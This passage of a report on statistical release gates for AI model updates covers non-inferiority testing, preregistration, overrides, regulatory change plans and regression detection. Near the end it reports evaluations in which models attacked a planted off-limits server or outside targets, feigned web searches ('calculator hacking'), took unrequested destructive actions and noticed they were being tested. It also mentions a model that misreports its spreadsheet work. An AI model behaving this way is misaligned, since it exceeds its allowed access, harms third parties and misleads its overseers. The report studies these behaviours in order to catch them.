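2. Protected behaviours: the candidate passes the non-inferiority test for every behaviour on the list.
3. Benefit: the candidate completes more tasks.
4. Cost: the candidate costs less per task.

The developer runs each step at the full 5% level and stops at the first failure. Statisticians call this fixed-sequence testing, and *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) stresses that the order must be set before anyone looks at the data. The developer does not need to divide the 5% among the steps, for a reason close to the one behind the intersection-union test. To make any false claim, the developer must pass the first step whose claim is false, which happens at most 5% of the time.

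This procedure only requires a model to pass each step, so a 0.1-point difference in safety does not decide between two models that pass, as it would under a strict lexicographic rule.

Medical researchers routinely use such sequences, which they call hierarchical testing or gatekeeping. *Development and validation of a voice-based conversational artificial intelligence coaching agent*, the protocol for a trial with elite athletes, ranks four hypotheses about anxiety and self-confidence. The researchers will test each hypothesis at the 5% significance level only if all the earlier ones have succeeded, and will report any results after a failure as descriptive. The share of breast cancer trials using these methods rose from 9% in the oldest group to 71% in the most recent, according to *Methods and Designs of Modern Breast Cancer Confirmatory Trials*.

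Of the 146 breast cancer trials with a hierarchy, 80% tested overall survival after the first step, though few outcomes matter more to patients. One reason for such an order, according to the FDA, is that too few patients may die during a trial to give adequate power, and a failure at the first step would stop all later tests. *The need for further guidance on the handling of multiple outcomes*, a review of the methodological literature, reports advice to rank outcomes by importance, which can conflict with ordering them by statistical power.

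The conflict is less serious for a release gate. If the developer will release the candidate only when all four steps succeed, the order does not affect the decision, since any failure means keeping the incumbent. Putting safety first then saves money, because the developer does not pay for later tests of an unsafe model. The order does matter if some later steps are optional, or if the developer wants to make claims about a model that failed one of them.

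Candidate D illustrates the difficulty. Suppose the tests gave these invented results.

| Step | Requirement | Measured change | Standard error | Lower bound | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Above −1 point | +0.5 | 0.4 | −0.2 | Pass |
| Honest reporting | Above −1 point | 0.0 | 0.5 | −0.8 | Pass |
| Task success | Above 0 points | +1.0 | 0.9 | −0.5 | Fail |
| Saving per task | Above $0 | $0.10 | $0.02 | | Not tested |

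D's saving of 10 cents is five standard errors from zero, but the procedure never tests it. If cost had been tested before task success, D would have passed the cost test easily. *The Contribution of Bayesian Methods in Solving the Paradoxes* objects to hierarchical tests because a measure that succeeds in one order can go untested in another, even though researchers have already paid to collect the data.

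The objection is fair where the order is arbitrary, as it is between task success and cost, but few people would call it arbitrary to put safety before both. A developer that would accept either benefit can replace the last two steps with a single requirement that at least one of them improves, and test each at 2.5%. The lower bound on the saving is then $0.10 − 1.96 × $0.02, or about 6 cents, so D passes. Safety and honesty are still tested at 5%, and the chance of releasing a model that breaks a margin or brings neither benefit is still at most 5%.

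The developer can do slightly better by passing on unused error. *An Application of Graphical Approach to Construct Multiple Testing Procedures* explains this with two hypotheses: after the first succeeds at 2.5%, researchers may test the second at the full 5%. For D, passing the test on saving would raise the level for task success back to 5%, but D's one-point gain would still fall short. The same paper considers a drug that has already proved non-inferior on its main measure. The team could next try to show that the drug is superior on that measure or on a secondary one. Both routes make sense, so the paper recommends planning for both instead of putting them in a fixed order.

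### Choosing among many candidates

The developer may train dozens of candidates with different data or settings and want to release the best one that passes. If it tests each one at the 5% level and releases any that passes, the guarantee fails for the same reason as with the burn drug, because each harmful candidate has its own chance of passing by luck. If 20 candidates were all exactly at the margin and their results were independent, the chance of at least one passing would be 64%.

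Zhang and colleagues simulated 100 candidates, each tested on 2,048 examples. Every candidate had a true loss of 2.05 points, which exceeded the margin of 2, so releasing any of them was a false release. Accepting any candidate that passed at the 5% level led to a false release in 97.5% of trials. Dividing that level by 100, the number of candidates, reduced the rate to 3.0%. The simulation is harsher than most real searches because all the candidates were harmful and their results were independent. Versions of one model tend to pass or fail together.

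The underlying theory comes from *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021), which describes how to choose a setting for a model that is already trained, such as how confident an image classifier must be before it reports an object. The method tests, for each possible setting, the null hypothesis that the setting makes too many errors, and allows only settings for which the data reject that hypothesis. Zhang and colleagues apply the same reasoning to whole models, which gives a developer three safe ways to search.

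The simplest way to handle many candidates is to keep two sets of data. The developer compares candidates as often as it likes on development data, picks one, and tests it once on data not used to choose it. This final test can still use the full 5% significance level. The drawback is that if the chosen candidate fails, the attempt is over, even if the runner-up would have passed.

A second way is to divide the error level among the candidates. With B, C and D, each is tested on all its requirements at 1.67%, with no further division for the number of requirements. The developer may then release any candidate that passes, and Angelopoulos and colleagues show that it may even use the same data to pick the best of them. The chosen candidate's score on that data will tend to overstate its performance, so Zhang and colleagues advise reporting performance on separate data. For a single requirement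 like honesty, an equally honest candidate would need 2,800 prompts for 80% power if tested alone, about 4,000 if three candidates share the 5%, and about 7,700 if 100 do.

The third method is to fix the order of the candidates in advance and test them one by one at the full 5% level, stopping at the first failure. Suppose development data suggest the order D, C, B. If D and C pass and B fails, the developer can release either D or C. If B had been first, its failure would have ended testing and the developer would have kept the incumbent, although D and C were both acceptable. A bad order therefore reduces power but does not increase false releases. When the best starting point is unclear, Angelopoulos and colleagues allow several starting points and divide the error level among them.

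*Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (2026) applies a correction of this kind to methods for adjusting the confidence that language models attach to their answers. It adopts the best method that passes and otherwise keeps the original. One of its tests uses bets against the null hypothesis, as Zhou and colleagues do. For a candidate to pass, the stake has to reach the number of candidates divided by 0.05, which is 20 for one candidate and 200 for ten.

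Dividing the error level can be stricter than necessary when candidates have a known structure. Joshi, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *MultiRisk*, set thresholds for several filters on a language model's replies, in order of priority. Because raising a filter's threshold always makes it act less often, their method can avoid a correction they consider overly conservative for the problem. Separately trained models have no such ordering, because more training might improve honesty in one version and damage it in the next. A developer comparing them therefore needs one of the general methods.

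Separating the search from the final test predates all of these papers. *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017) introduced Seldonian algorithms, which limit the probability of undesirable behaviour to a level the user sets. As Zhang and colleagues describe them, these algorithms select a candidate, then test its safety, and may return no solution. According to the 2017 paper, the strict versions tend to need too much data to be practical, and it recommends "quasi-Seldonian" versions that meet the limit only approximately. A developer who uses the normal bound instead of Hoeffding's likewise accepts an approximate guarantee in order to need less data.

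A failed test ends the attempt under all these methods. A developer who repairs the candidate and retests it on the same data has in effect added another candidate to the search, as has one who reuses a test set for successive releases.

### Releasing part of an update

A search can also recover some of the benefit of an update that would fail as a whole. Zhang and colleagues do this by blending the parameters of the incumbent and the update. In their constructed case, the full update gains 14 points on seven slices and loses 6 on the eighth. With a margin of 1 point, the developer can move only a sixth of the way from the incumbent to the update, for an average gain of 1.9 points. If the developer can blend two parts of the model separately, it can adopt the full update for one part and 37.5% of the update for the other, for an average gain of 6.7 points.

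Sampling error reduces both figures. With 2,048 test examples per slice and 441 possible blends of each kind, the released models gained an average of 1.3 points with a single blend and 4.8 with two. Neither method released a harmful model in any of its 4,000 trials. But Zhang and colleagues built the case so that most of the damage came from one part of the model, and they say this is no evidence that damage is concentrated that way in real networks.

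They then ran the whole procedure on their handwritten-digit networks. They divided the 1,797 images among training, development, testing and final reporting. In the first experiment, they continued training the incumbent on only the digits 0 to 4. Average accuracy fell from 94.8% to 73.0% as the network forgot the other five digits. Blending this network with the incumbent brought accuracy back to about 94.9%. In the second experiment, they continued training on all ten digits, and accuracy rose to 95.9%, slightly higher than any of the blends.

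They ran each experiment five times and proposed the best blend from each run for release. The gate refused all ten proposals. On the separate reporting images, five of the ten had lost nothing on any digit, and three had each lost a net of one image on their worst digit. The other two had lost 5.6 and 11.4 points on a digit, well over the 3-point margin. So at least some of the refusals may have been correct, but with about 36 test images per digit, the gate could not distinguish these two proposals from the other eight.

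Zhang and colleagues calculate that, with Hoeffding's bound, an update with no measured change would need about 6,700 images of each digit to pass. The proposals would also have failed a sharper test. Even if a candidate and the incumbent agreed on all 36 images of a digit, the rule of three would not rule out a loss of about 8 points.

Zhang and colleagues did not test a large language model, and they say their results do not show that developers could certify an update to one with a realistic amount of testing. Their simulations confirm that the error rates are consistent with the proofs when the assumptions hold. Simulations cannot show whether a developer can write 6,000 independent, representative prompts for each of ten behaviours and grade the answers reliably.

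## Fixing the rule before the results are known

The 5% limit on false releases holds only if the developer chooses the measures, margins and tests before seeing the candidate's results. Candidate C, for example, would have passed its honesty test if the margin had been 1.5 points instead of 1. A team that had spent months on C could probably find a plausible argument for 1.5, and might sincerely believe it.

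To guard against this, the developer preregisters the measures, margins and decision rule by recording them, with a date, before anyone sees the results. A preregistered margin can still be bad, but C's score cannot have influenced it.

### What the registration has to settle

If the registration leaves a choice open, the developer can make it after seeing the results. Margins and error levels are the obvious choices to register, but others matter as much.

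The registration has to identify the exact incumbent, because a product with one name may run on several model versions, with different standing instructions and settings, and each may score differently. It also has to fix the graders, since replacing a grading model can change the scores of both the incumbent and the candidate. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) ties each test verdict to the version tested, the version of the checking program and the environment of the run. It treats a candidate repaired after a failure as a new candidate with a new identity.

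Missing results also need a rule, because requests time out and graders crash. Dropping those cases helps a candidate that tends to time out on tasks it would have failed. *The Frontier Must Grow* (Schröder, 2026) describes software that repeatedly retrains a language model and decides whether to release the result. When it has to discard an attempt at a programming task, it counts the task as unsolved for whichever version made the attempt. This penalises the candidate for its own lost attempts, but losing one of the incumbent's attempts lowers the score the candidate has to match. A stricter rule would count a missing answer as a failure for the candidate and a success for the incumbent. Under that rule, 20 missing answers from C out of 2,000 could use up the whole 1-point margin, so the registration should allow a limited number of reruns.

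Here is a registration that the developer of the office assistant could have written before testing C. All of it is invented.

| Item | Entry (invented) |
|---|---|
| Date | 2 March, before either version has answered a test prompt |
| Incumbent | The version in service on 2 March, with a checksum of its parameters, its standing instructions and its settings |
| Candidates | C only, identified in the same way |
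| Graders | Honesty: one grading model, version fixed, with people checking 500 of its verdicts. Safety: two people per answer. Success and cost: automatic logs |
| Sampling | Office tasks drawn at random from customers' requests, and harmful requests from a collection the training team has never seen. Both versions answer every prompt once |
| Decision | Release C only if it meets all five requirements below, each tested at the 5% level with a normal bound |
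| Power | 80% for all five together, if estimates from separate development data are right |
| Missing results | Rerun once, then count against C |
| Amendments | Before testing, any change, with a date and a reason. After testing starts, only new grounds for refusal |
| Override | The head of safety may block C. Only the chief executive may release C after a failure, with a signed record |
| Fallback | Keep the incumbent |

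| Order | Requirement (invented) | Expected result | Prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Harmful requests declined: loss under 1 point | −0.1 points | 2,600 |
| 2 | Task success: any gain | +4 points | 1,400 |
| 3 | Cost per task: under $1.20 | $1.10 | The same 1,400 |
| 4 | Honest reporting, all tasks: loss under 1 point | −0.5 points | 19,000 |
| 5 | Honest reporting, spreadsheets: loss under 3 points | −0.5 points | 800 of the 19,000 |

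The number of prompts for each test comes from the formula for a single test. Cost is far enough below its limit that its test should almost never fail, so almost all the risk of wrongly refusing C comes from the other four tests. Each of those needs about 94.6% power to give 80% power overall, because 0.946⁴ is about 0.80. Honesty needs by far the most prompts because C's expected loss on it is half the margin. The honesty tests come last so that the developer doesn't have to run them if C fails an earlier test.

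If 19,000 prompts are too many, the developer has to decide on 2 March what to do about it. It can accept a greater chance of rejecting C, or argue for a wider margin before anyone knows whether C needs one to pass.

### A rule that software can apply

If the developer writes the rule in machine-readable form, software can apply it without anyone having to interpret it. *Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci* (Renggli, Karlaš and colleagues, 2019) describes an early system of this kind. Programmers already used tools that test every change to a program and report a pass or a failure. ease.ml/ci did the same for machine-learning models, which in 2019 were mostly classifiers.

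A user writes a condition with three quantities: the accuracy of the new model (n), the accuracy of the old one (o) and the share of predictions that differ between them (d). One example is

`n - o > 0.02 +/- 0.01`

which requires the new model to be more than 2 points more accurate, with the difference estimated to within 1 point. The condition is true if the measured gain is above 3 points and false if it is below 1. Anything between is "Unknown".

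The user also chooses a mode, which determines how the system treats an Unknown result. The mode free of false positives treats Unknown as false and rejects the model, while the mode free of false negatives treats it as true and accepts the model. The office assistant's honesty requirement could be written as `n - o > -0.01 +/- 0.005` if n and o stood for honesty. This is a non-inferiority test in the first mode, where a candidate passes if its measured loss is below half a point, and a no-detected-harm rule in the second.

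Renggli and colleagues recommend the second mode for two conditions they link to safety, a minimum accuracy and a cap on changed predictions. In this mode, the new model passes if the test is inconclusive. That may suit a check meant to catch gross errors, but when a safety requirement has a margin that matters, an inconclusive test should block the release.

The system also calculates how many labelled test examples the user has to supply. In the example, the user wants 99.99% reliability over 32 successive models, with the developer learning each result. The basic method uses Hoeffding's inequality and estimates n and o separately, each to within half a point. It needs

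ln(2 × 2³² / 0.0001) / (2 × 0.005²) ≈ 642,000 labels.

The 2³² is the number of possible sequences of 32 passes and failures, any of which might influence what the developer tries next. If the developer does not see the results, 32 replaces 2³² and the requirement falls to about 267,000 labels. Renggli and colleagues consider 30,000 to 60,000 labels practical for 32 models, so both requirements are too high.

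Renggli and colleagues reduce the number of test examples needed by using the overlap between versions' predictions. If the two models disagree on at most 10% of cases, the difference in accuracy varies much less, and about 67,000 examples are enough. Only the cases on which the models disagree need labels. The paper puts this at 2,188 labels per new model, or about three hours' work at five seconds each. But the formula behind 2,188 leaves out the allowance for 32 successive tests, and labelling a tenth of the 67,000 examples would take about 6,700 labels.

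Renggli and colleagues tried three conditions on eight successive models that a team had entered in a 2019 competition to recognise emotions in text. All three conditions left the seventh model in place, although they say the developer would ideally have wanted the eighth accepted. Results on the test data supported keeping the seventh. In this small example, following a written rule apparently led to a better choice than following the developer's preference would have.

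The 2019 language covers only accuracy and changed predictions, so a user cannot set a separate limit for one slice.

### A gate with four checks

Schröder's release gate compares a retrained model with the current one and releases the new model only if it passes four checks on material it was not trained on.

| Check | Requirement | Kind of rule |
|---|---|---|
| Improvement | Significantly more wins than losses on new tasks, at the 5% level | Statistical test |
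| Retention | Accuracy on each earlier release's test may fall by at most 0.05 | Point estimate |
| Anchor | Accuracy on a fixed set of general tasks may fall by at most 0.02 | Point estimate |
| Serving | The model, once installed, gives matching answers on at least 75% of up to eight tasks | Match rate |

The improvement check is an exact sign test, which counts the tasks that only one of the two models solved and calculates how often two equally good models would produce a split that uneven. Related tasks count as one. The retention and anchor checks use only the measured loss. The software reports a confidence interval for the anchor check, but the interval does not affect the decision. The gate therefore requires stronger evidence of a gain than of the absence of a loss.

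With few questions, a rule based on point estimates can reject a good model or accept a worse one. Schröder points out that on a 40-question anchor test, one net lost answer is a drop of 0.025, so a limit of 0.02 allows no net loss. If the two models disagree on a tenth of the questions, a new model that is truly as good as the old one fails about 40% of the time, and one that is truly 5 points worse passes about 22% of the time. Schröder has since built a 200-question test and added an option to set the limit as a number of lost answers.

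A retention limit of 0.05 has the same weakness. On an earlier test of 100 questions, a new model that truly loses 12% of the questions and gains 4% is 8 points less accurate, but it still passes about a quarter of the time. The content of the test also matters. Schröder notes that the retention test for factual knowledge contains facts that the earlier release was never taught, so passing it does not show that the model has kept what it learned.

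The software counts any check it has not measured as a failure. This is a good default, because otherwise a crashed test, or one that nobody ran, would look the same as a pass. But this default covers only the checks that the software requires. The gate can also include extra "canary" tasks, and it skips that step if none are supplied. Schröder found that one part of the system had been calling the gate with no canary tasks, and changed it to supply up to 20.

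The comparison with the current release is exact because only a model trained from that release can replace it, and the software makes the switch only if the current release is still the one the gate tested against.

Schröder's main experiments, which trained a 4-billion-parameter model to predict what short programs print, used a simpler gate than this one. It accepted any net gain on 400 programs. All 12 candidates passed in each of the last two series, although a separate exam found no significant improvement in two of the candidates from the earlier series. These experiments therefore provide little evidence of how often the four checks would err in practice.

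### Plans that a regulator sees first

A developer that registers a rule privately can also change it privately. Some regulators ask to see the criteria before a product changes.

In the United States, the maker of a medical device can ask the FDA to approve future changes in advance. It submits a predetermined change control plan, and once the FDA has authorised the plan, the maker can carry out the changes in it without a new application for each. Under guidance that the FDA finalised in December 2024, a plan for a device that uses AI has three parts:

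- a description of the planned modifications,
- a protocol for developing and testing them, with the acceptance criteria that each has to meet, and
- an assessment of their impact, which covers the benefits and risks of each change and of the changes together.

The protocol resembles a registration, except that somebody outside the company has to agree to it.

When the FDA first proposed these plans, it described them only in general terms. In December 2020, it began a research project with the University of California, San Francisco to design the tests, titled *Safe Algorithmic Change Protocols for Modifications to AI/ML-based Software*. The project considers updating a device either because its model's accuracy declines as diseases, patients and clinical practice change, or because new data could improve the model. For improvements, the researchers planned a method that reuses one benchmark,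 because collecting new test data for every small change may be impractical.

Since an approved device can become less accurate, its acceptance criteria need a floor as well as a margin.

These plans suit products with narrow tasks. A company that makes software for reading chest scans can list the changes it expects to make. The developer of a general assistant can state the purpose of an update, but retraining may change the assistant's behaviour on any task, so the description of modifications would be incomplete and the plan would have to rely mostly on its acceptance criteria.

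The EU's version, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, covers general-purpose models directly. Independent experts prepared this voluntary code, and companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act (European Commission, 2025). Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have signed it, while xAI has signed only the chapter on safety and security.

That chapter, in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), applies to the most advanced models and to "systemic" risks, meaning large-scale harm, for instance from a model that can help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons. Each company must write a framework that includes its acceptance criteria. For the main risks, these must be measurable tiers of capability, including at least one that the model has not reached. The company may release the model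 only if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise, it must take steps such as withholding, restricting or withdrawing the model, then add safeguards and assess the risks again.

The Code also requires a "safety margin", which works in the opposite direction from a non-inferiority margin. The company must keep this distance from an unacceptable level of risk, in case its tests missed some of what the model can do or people get round its safeguards. The Code specifies neither the size of this margin nor an error level, but it lists sample size and statistical power among the ways to show that an evaluation is sound.

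A company has to confirm its framework at least two weeks before it puts a model on the market. The criteria are therefore set before the release, but not necessarily before the company has its test results. Each later change to the framework needs a version number, a date and an explanation, and the company has to send the new text to the EU's AI Office within five business days, so the regulator would at least see a convenient late change.

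The Code's closest equivalent to a comparison with an incumbent is its treatment of models that are "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The company compares one model version with another, separately for each risk. If a model qualifies, the company need not give outside evaluators free access to it for monitoring after release, or publish a summary of its safety report. *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, an article on Kris Yotam's wiki, adds that such a model can also be exempt from independent external evaluation. According to the article, the judgement rests on comparable benchmark scores and similar characteristics, such as architecture, and companies usually have this information only about their own models.

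For a developer that updates a model often, the previous version is a natural reference. The comparison is a kind of non-inferiority test in which a higher score is worse, because the benchmarks measure dangerous abilities. A developer that treats "no significant difference" as "comparable" has in effect adopted a no-detected-harm rule. A stricter developer would set a margin for the increase in score and require the upper confidence bound on that increase to stay below it.

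The safety chapter sets no criteria for benefit or for ordinary protected behaviours. A signatory could comply fully and still release a version of the office assistant that misreports its work on spreadsheets.

### When testers discover something new

The main objection to fixing a rule early is that people learn from testing. A rule registered in March cannot include a test for a fault that nobody notices until April. If OpenAI had registered a rule before the GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users, the rule might well have had no test for flattery, and the update might have met every requirement.

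Registering a rule does not fix a bad test, either. Schröder registered a criterion that required each of three rounds of training to improve the model in at least three of four repetitions. All four repetitions met this criterion on his original exam. But the exam consisted of questions that the starting model had failed, so even random changes would have made the first round look like progress. He then registered new criteria for a fresh exam of 2,340 questions that were not selected this way. Average accuracy rose only from 8.3% to 8.7% in the first round, which was within the range of chance, and the model did not meet the new criteria. The second and third rounds brought gains of 5.0 and 2.9 points.

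Readers can judge how much the first success meant because the exam and the criterion were on record. That record would have been less useful to users of a released model, because the model would already have been in use by the time they could make that judgment.

A developer can act on late discoveries without losing the guarantee if, once results are known, amendments can only go one way. People may add reasons to refuse a candidate but not reasons to accept it. Let A mean that the candidate passes the registered rule and V that somebody vetoes it. For a candidate with an unacceptable loss,

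P(release) = P(A and not V) ≤ P(A) ≤ 0.05.

This holds whatever the reason for the veto, even one testers thought of after studying every result, because a veto can only turn a release into a refusal.

Loosening a margin has the opposite effect. Suppose a candidate's true loss of honesty is exactly 1 point and the disagreement rate is the same as C's. The developer tests the candidate on 2,000 prompts with a registered margin of 1 point.

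| Response if the candidate fails | Chance of release |
|---|---|
| Keep the 1-point margin | 5% |
| Widen the margin to 1.5 points | 28% |
| Widen the margin to 2 points | 68% |

A developer willing to widen the margin as far as necessary would release the candidate every time.

After a veto, the developer has to keep the incumbent. Turning to the runner-up would add a second chance of a false release, unless the developer had already divided the error level among several candidates in the registration.

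Before any results arrive, the developer can tighten or loosen the rule. Schröder amended the registration for his later experiments once, before he had any of their results. The developer can also revise the rule between candidates, as long as the next test uses data that did not prompt the revision. In a statement published alongside the European Commission's *Code of Practice* (2025), the experts who chaired the drafting of its safety chapter similarly called for regular reviews of the EU's rules, for example every two years, with emergency updates only in very rare cases.

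One-way amendments disadvantage a candidate when a late discovery favours it. Suppose testers find that a faulty grader marked some of C's honest reports as false. They should correct the grader, but they noticed the fault because C failed, and they would not have looked as hard for errors that helped C. The safest course is to register the corrected grader and test C on new prompts, with an error level that accounts for the second attempt.

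### What late vetoes cost

Late vetoes also block good updates. Suppose an acceptable candidate has an 80% chance of passing the registered rule, and each added check wrongly blocks it 5% of the time, independently of the others. Its chance of release falls to 62% with five added checks and to 48% with ten.

An unrestricted search for problems makes false alarms much more likely. If reviewers examine 50 slices that were not registered in advance and veto the candidate for any loss that is significant at the 5% level, they will raise at least one false alarm 92% of the time, even if the update harmed nothing. The chance of release falls from 80% to about 6%. Testing each slice at the 0.1% level would reduce the chance of a false alarm to about 5%, but the reviewers would miss more real losses.

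Delaying the release after a late finding is usually better than cancelling it. The testers write down the loss they suspect, set a margin for it and test for it on new prompts. The second test will probably show the loss again if it is real, but not if it was due to chance. Testers could have checked a flattery problem this way in days. Some findings need no second test, such as a confirmed case in which the assistant deleted a customer's files without permission.

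Delaying an update can be harmful when the incumbent is less safe than the candidate, as it is with candidate D. Anyone who vetoes an update should therefore state what harm keeping the incumbent will cause.

### Overrides and their records

Someone in the company will usually have the power to release a model that has failed the acceptance criteria. The registration should name this person, because otherwise it omits the most important part of the decision. Preferably, the person should not be the head of the team that built the candidate.

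The effect on the error rate is easy to calculate. If the gate passes 5% of unacceptable candidates and managers release a share q of those it stops, the rate of false release becomes

0.05 + 0.95 × q.

If managers release one in ten failed candidates, the rate is 14.5%, almost three times the registered rate. Managers may release mostly good candidates that failed by bad luck, but we can judge that only from their record, because the gate's statistics no longer apply.

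A useful record of an override would include

- the requirement that the candidate failed, with the measured difference and its confidence bound,
- the reason for releasing it anyway, and any objections from staff,
- the names of those who decided, and the date, and
- the evidence that would lead them to withdraw the model, with a date for checking it.

Companies should write down their reasons before the release, since reasons written afterwards will reflect how things turned out. The EU Code calls for similar information about every release it covers, including how the company reached its decision, whether outsiders influenced it, and what foreseeable conditions would invalidate its justification. Companies also have to keep records of their key decisions to show the AI Office on request.

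Schröder records deviations, with their dates, in the same file as the settings fixed before the run. One early series stopped because a disk filled up. He recorded it as "not evaluated" and ran it again, and only one of the four repetitions met the criterion. Without the entry for the interrupted series, a reader could not tell whether he had repeated it because of the disk or because he disliked the first results.

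The gate must also be able to stop a release. Jarmak distinguishes an advisory review, which can reject an action without preventing it, from an effective gate, whose decision controls what can happen next. For a model update, the deployment software should block any new version that has neither a pass nor a signed override. Otherwise, an engineer in a hurry can release a failed candidate without anyone approving an override.

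## Finding regressions before and after release

A release gate can block an update only for regressions that someone has measured. Developers look for these in stages, from running quick tests on every new build to observing real users.

| Stage | What goes in | What it can detect | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed regression suite | Saved prompts, many from past failures | The return of a known fault | Faults that nobody has saved a prompt for |
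| Behavioural tests | Pairs of inputs that should get matching answers | Sensitivity to irrelevant details | Answers that are consistently wrong |
| Expert testing | Specialists with access to the candidate | New and complicated faults | How often a fault occurs in ordinary use |
| Replay of past work | Earlier requests from real users | How often faults occur in ordinary use | Very rare faults and new kinds of use |
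| Limited release | A small share of users | Faults in the live system | Faults too rare or too subtle for a small group |
| Live comparison | Users assigned at random to one version | Changes in what users do | Harm that users don't notice or that falls on others |
| Monitoring | Samples of live traffic and user complaints | Faults that begin after release | Faults that neither graders nor users recognise |

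### Fixed suites and altered inputs

The office assistant's regression suite might contain every spreadsheet task on which an earlier version falsely claimed to have checked the totals. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model released that September, describes similar tests with jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into helping with harmful requests. OpenAI reran jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing to make sure that Astra resisted them.

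OpenAI also retired two older test sets because recent models pass nearly every test in them. A developer still has reason to keep running such tests, because they can reveal regressions even when they can no longer show progress.

Behavioural tests vary an input in a way that should not change the answer, or should change it predictably. If a spam filter catches "Win a free iPhone now", it should also catch "Win a free smartphone now". The tester needs no new correct answer for the second message. Software engineers call this metamorphic testing, and Hossain, Chowdhury and Fuad (2026), in *Alteron*, use it to compare successive versions of a text classifier:

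1. A program alters labelled examples by fixed rules and saves the pairs, so that every version faces the same test.
2. Both versions classify the originals and the altered copies.
3. The program keeps only the originals that both versions classified correctly.
4. It flags a regression if the share of pairs with the expected result has fallen by more than a set threshold. Some kinds of regression block the release and others only produce a warning.

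The Alteron pilot followed one model through three updates: retraining, replacement by a smaller model trained to imitate it, and compression to 8-bit numbers. Running nine sets of tests on each update produced 27 reports containing 81 comparisons. Alteron flagged 16 regressions, 11 of them serious enough to block a release. All 16 involved superficial text changes such as extra spaces, capital letters and typing errors. The smaller model accounted for the most flags and compression for one.

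In one case, retraining raised accuracy from 46.5% to 72.6% on a test of whether one sentence follows from another. But among the 7,513 examples that both versions got right, the share of answers that stayed correct when the input had extra spaces fell from 69.1% to 44.7%, a drop too large for sampling error to explain. The starting model was weak, though, since guessing among the test's three possible answers would get about a third right.

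These were small classifiers that choose from a few labels, whereas an assistant writes free text, so a person or an automated grader has to judge whether two answers agree. Alteron's comparison uses only the original examples that both versions got right, so it leaves out negative flips on those examples. Its threshold applies to the measured change, which makes it a point-estimate rule. Such a rule becomes unreliable in the tool's quick mode, which has only a few examples per test.

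### Pass, block or send to review

*AGO AI Quality Gate* (Zeloni, Lo Conte and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate that a consulting firm uses for assistants that answer questions from a client's documents. Besides releasing or refusing a candidate, the gate can send it to a person for review, or label it "not evaluable" when there are no results to judge. A candidate with missing evidence cannot pass.

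The gate uses the test results to calculate the probability that the candidate's pass rate is more than 3 points below the incumbent's. In the stricter of two settings, the gate blocks the candidate if this probability is at least 80%, sends it to review if it is between 40% and 80%, and otherwise releases it.

Zeloni and colleagues simulated 1,000 comparisons for each of three kinds of candidate. The table gives the results with 200 test cases per version, next to those of a point-estimate rule with the same 3-point margin.

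| True change in pass rate | Point-estimate rule releases | AGO releases | AGO sends to review | AGO blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points worse | 29.3% | 22.2% | 41.6% | 36.2% |
| None | 82.1% | 76.2% | 21.1% | 2.7% |
| 5 points better | 99.8% | 99.4% | 0.6% | 0.0% |

With only 20 cases, the gate released 33.0% of the worse candidates and 51.4% of the unchanged ones.

A false release rate of 22% is high because the gate will release a candidate with a 39% chance of exceeding the margin. On the same 200 cases, a non-inferiority test at the 5% level would release about 1% of the worse candidates, but only about 22% of the unchanged ones. In AGO's looser setting, review starts at a 50% chance, which is almost the same as the point-estimate rule. The gate then released between 29.8% and 43.9% of the worse candidates, depending on the number of cases.

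The simulation did not include the reviewers' decisions. If reviewers approve more than about 17% of the harmful candidates they receive, more harmful updates will reach users than under the point-estimate rule. Reviewers are more likely to judge candidates correctly if they can order new tests than if they only reread the inconclusive results.

### What outside experts add

Expert testers can invent situations that the developer did not think of. OpenAI gave Astra very hard hacking problems and planted an off-limits server nearby that would have been easier to attack. At the highest reasoning effort, OpenAI's comparison model, GPT-5.6 Sol, mounted a substantial attack on the server in 55.4% of runs, while Astra never did.

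The UK government's AI Security Institute then tried a different simulation, in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs, for example by offering malicious code to a simulated open-source project. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it attacked them in 2 of 500. A developer who tested only with the planted server would have seen no sign of this behavior.

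A fault in the candidate is a regression only if the incumbent lacks it, so testers have to test both versions on the same scenarios. The results are weak evidence of how often a fault occurs in ordinary use.

### Replaying past work

Replay fills that gap by using real user requests. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues cut off past ChatGPT conversations just after a user's message and had a newer model write the next reply. An automated grader then counted misbehaviour. The share of bad replies served as a forecast, which the researchers checked after release by running the same grader on real conversations.

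When the true rate of a kind of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models, the replay forecasts got the direction right in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for a set of deliberately difficult prompts. But for GPT-5.4, the replay forecasts were no more accurate overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model.

Williams and colleagues made their largest error on "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched for something. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and found 35.2. They attribute most of their large errors to differences between the simulation and the live system. A confidence bound would not have covered this error, because it accounts only for sampling error, not for an unrealistic test. Replaying the same requests with both versions of the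 model removes the part of the error that the two versions share.

#### GPT-6 Astra on 54,218 coding tasks

OpenAI made such a paired comparison before releasing Astra. It took 54,218 tasks that its employees had given to Codex, its coding agent, and had both Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol produce a new final turn for each, keeping the preceding conversation fixed. Because an unreleased model acting on real systems could have caused the harm under study, another language model simulated the tool responses. That model could run code in a reconstructed copy of the workspace to make the responses realistic.

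A monitor then graded each turn for misaligned behaviour on a scale from 0 to 4. Level 3 is behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting data from cloud storage without asking. Level 4 is behaviour that is part of a broader misaligned plan.

| Result | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Flags at level 3 or above | 73 (0.135%) | 34 (0.063%) |
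| Flags at level 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Tasks flagged at level 1 or 2 | 19.46% | 13.62% |
| Reasoning showed awareness of a test | 2.8% | 9.6% |

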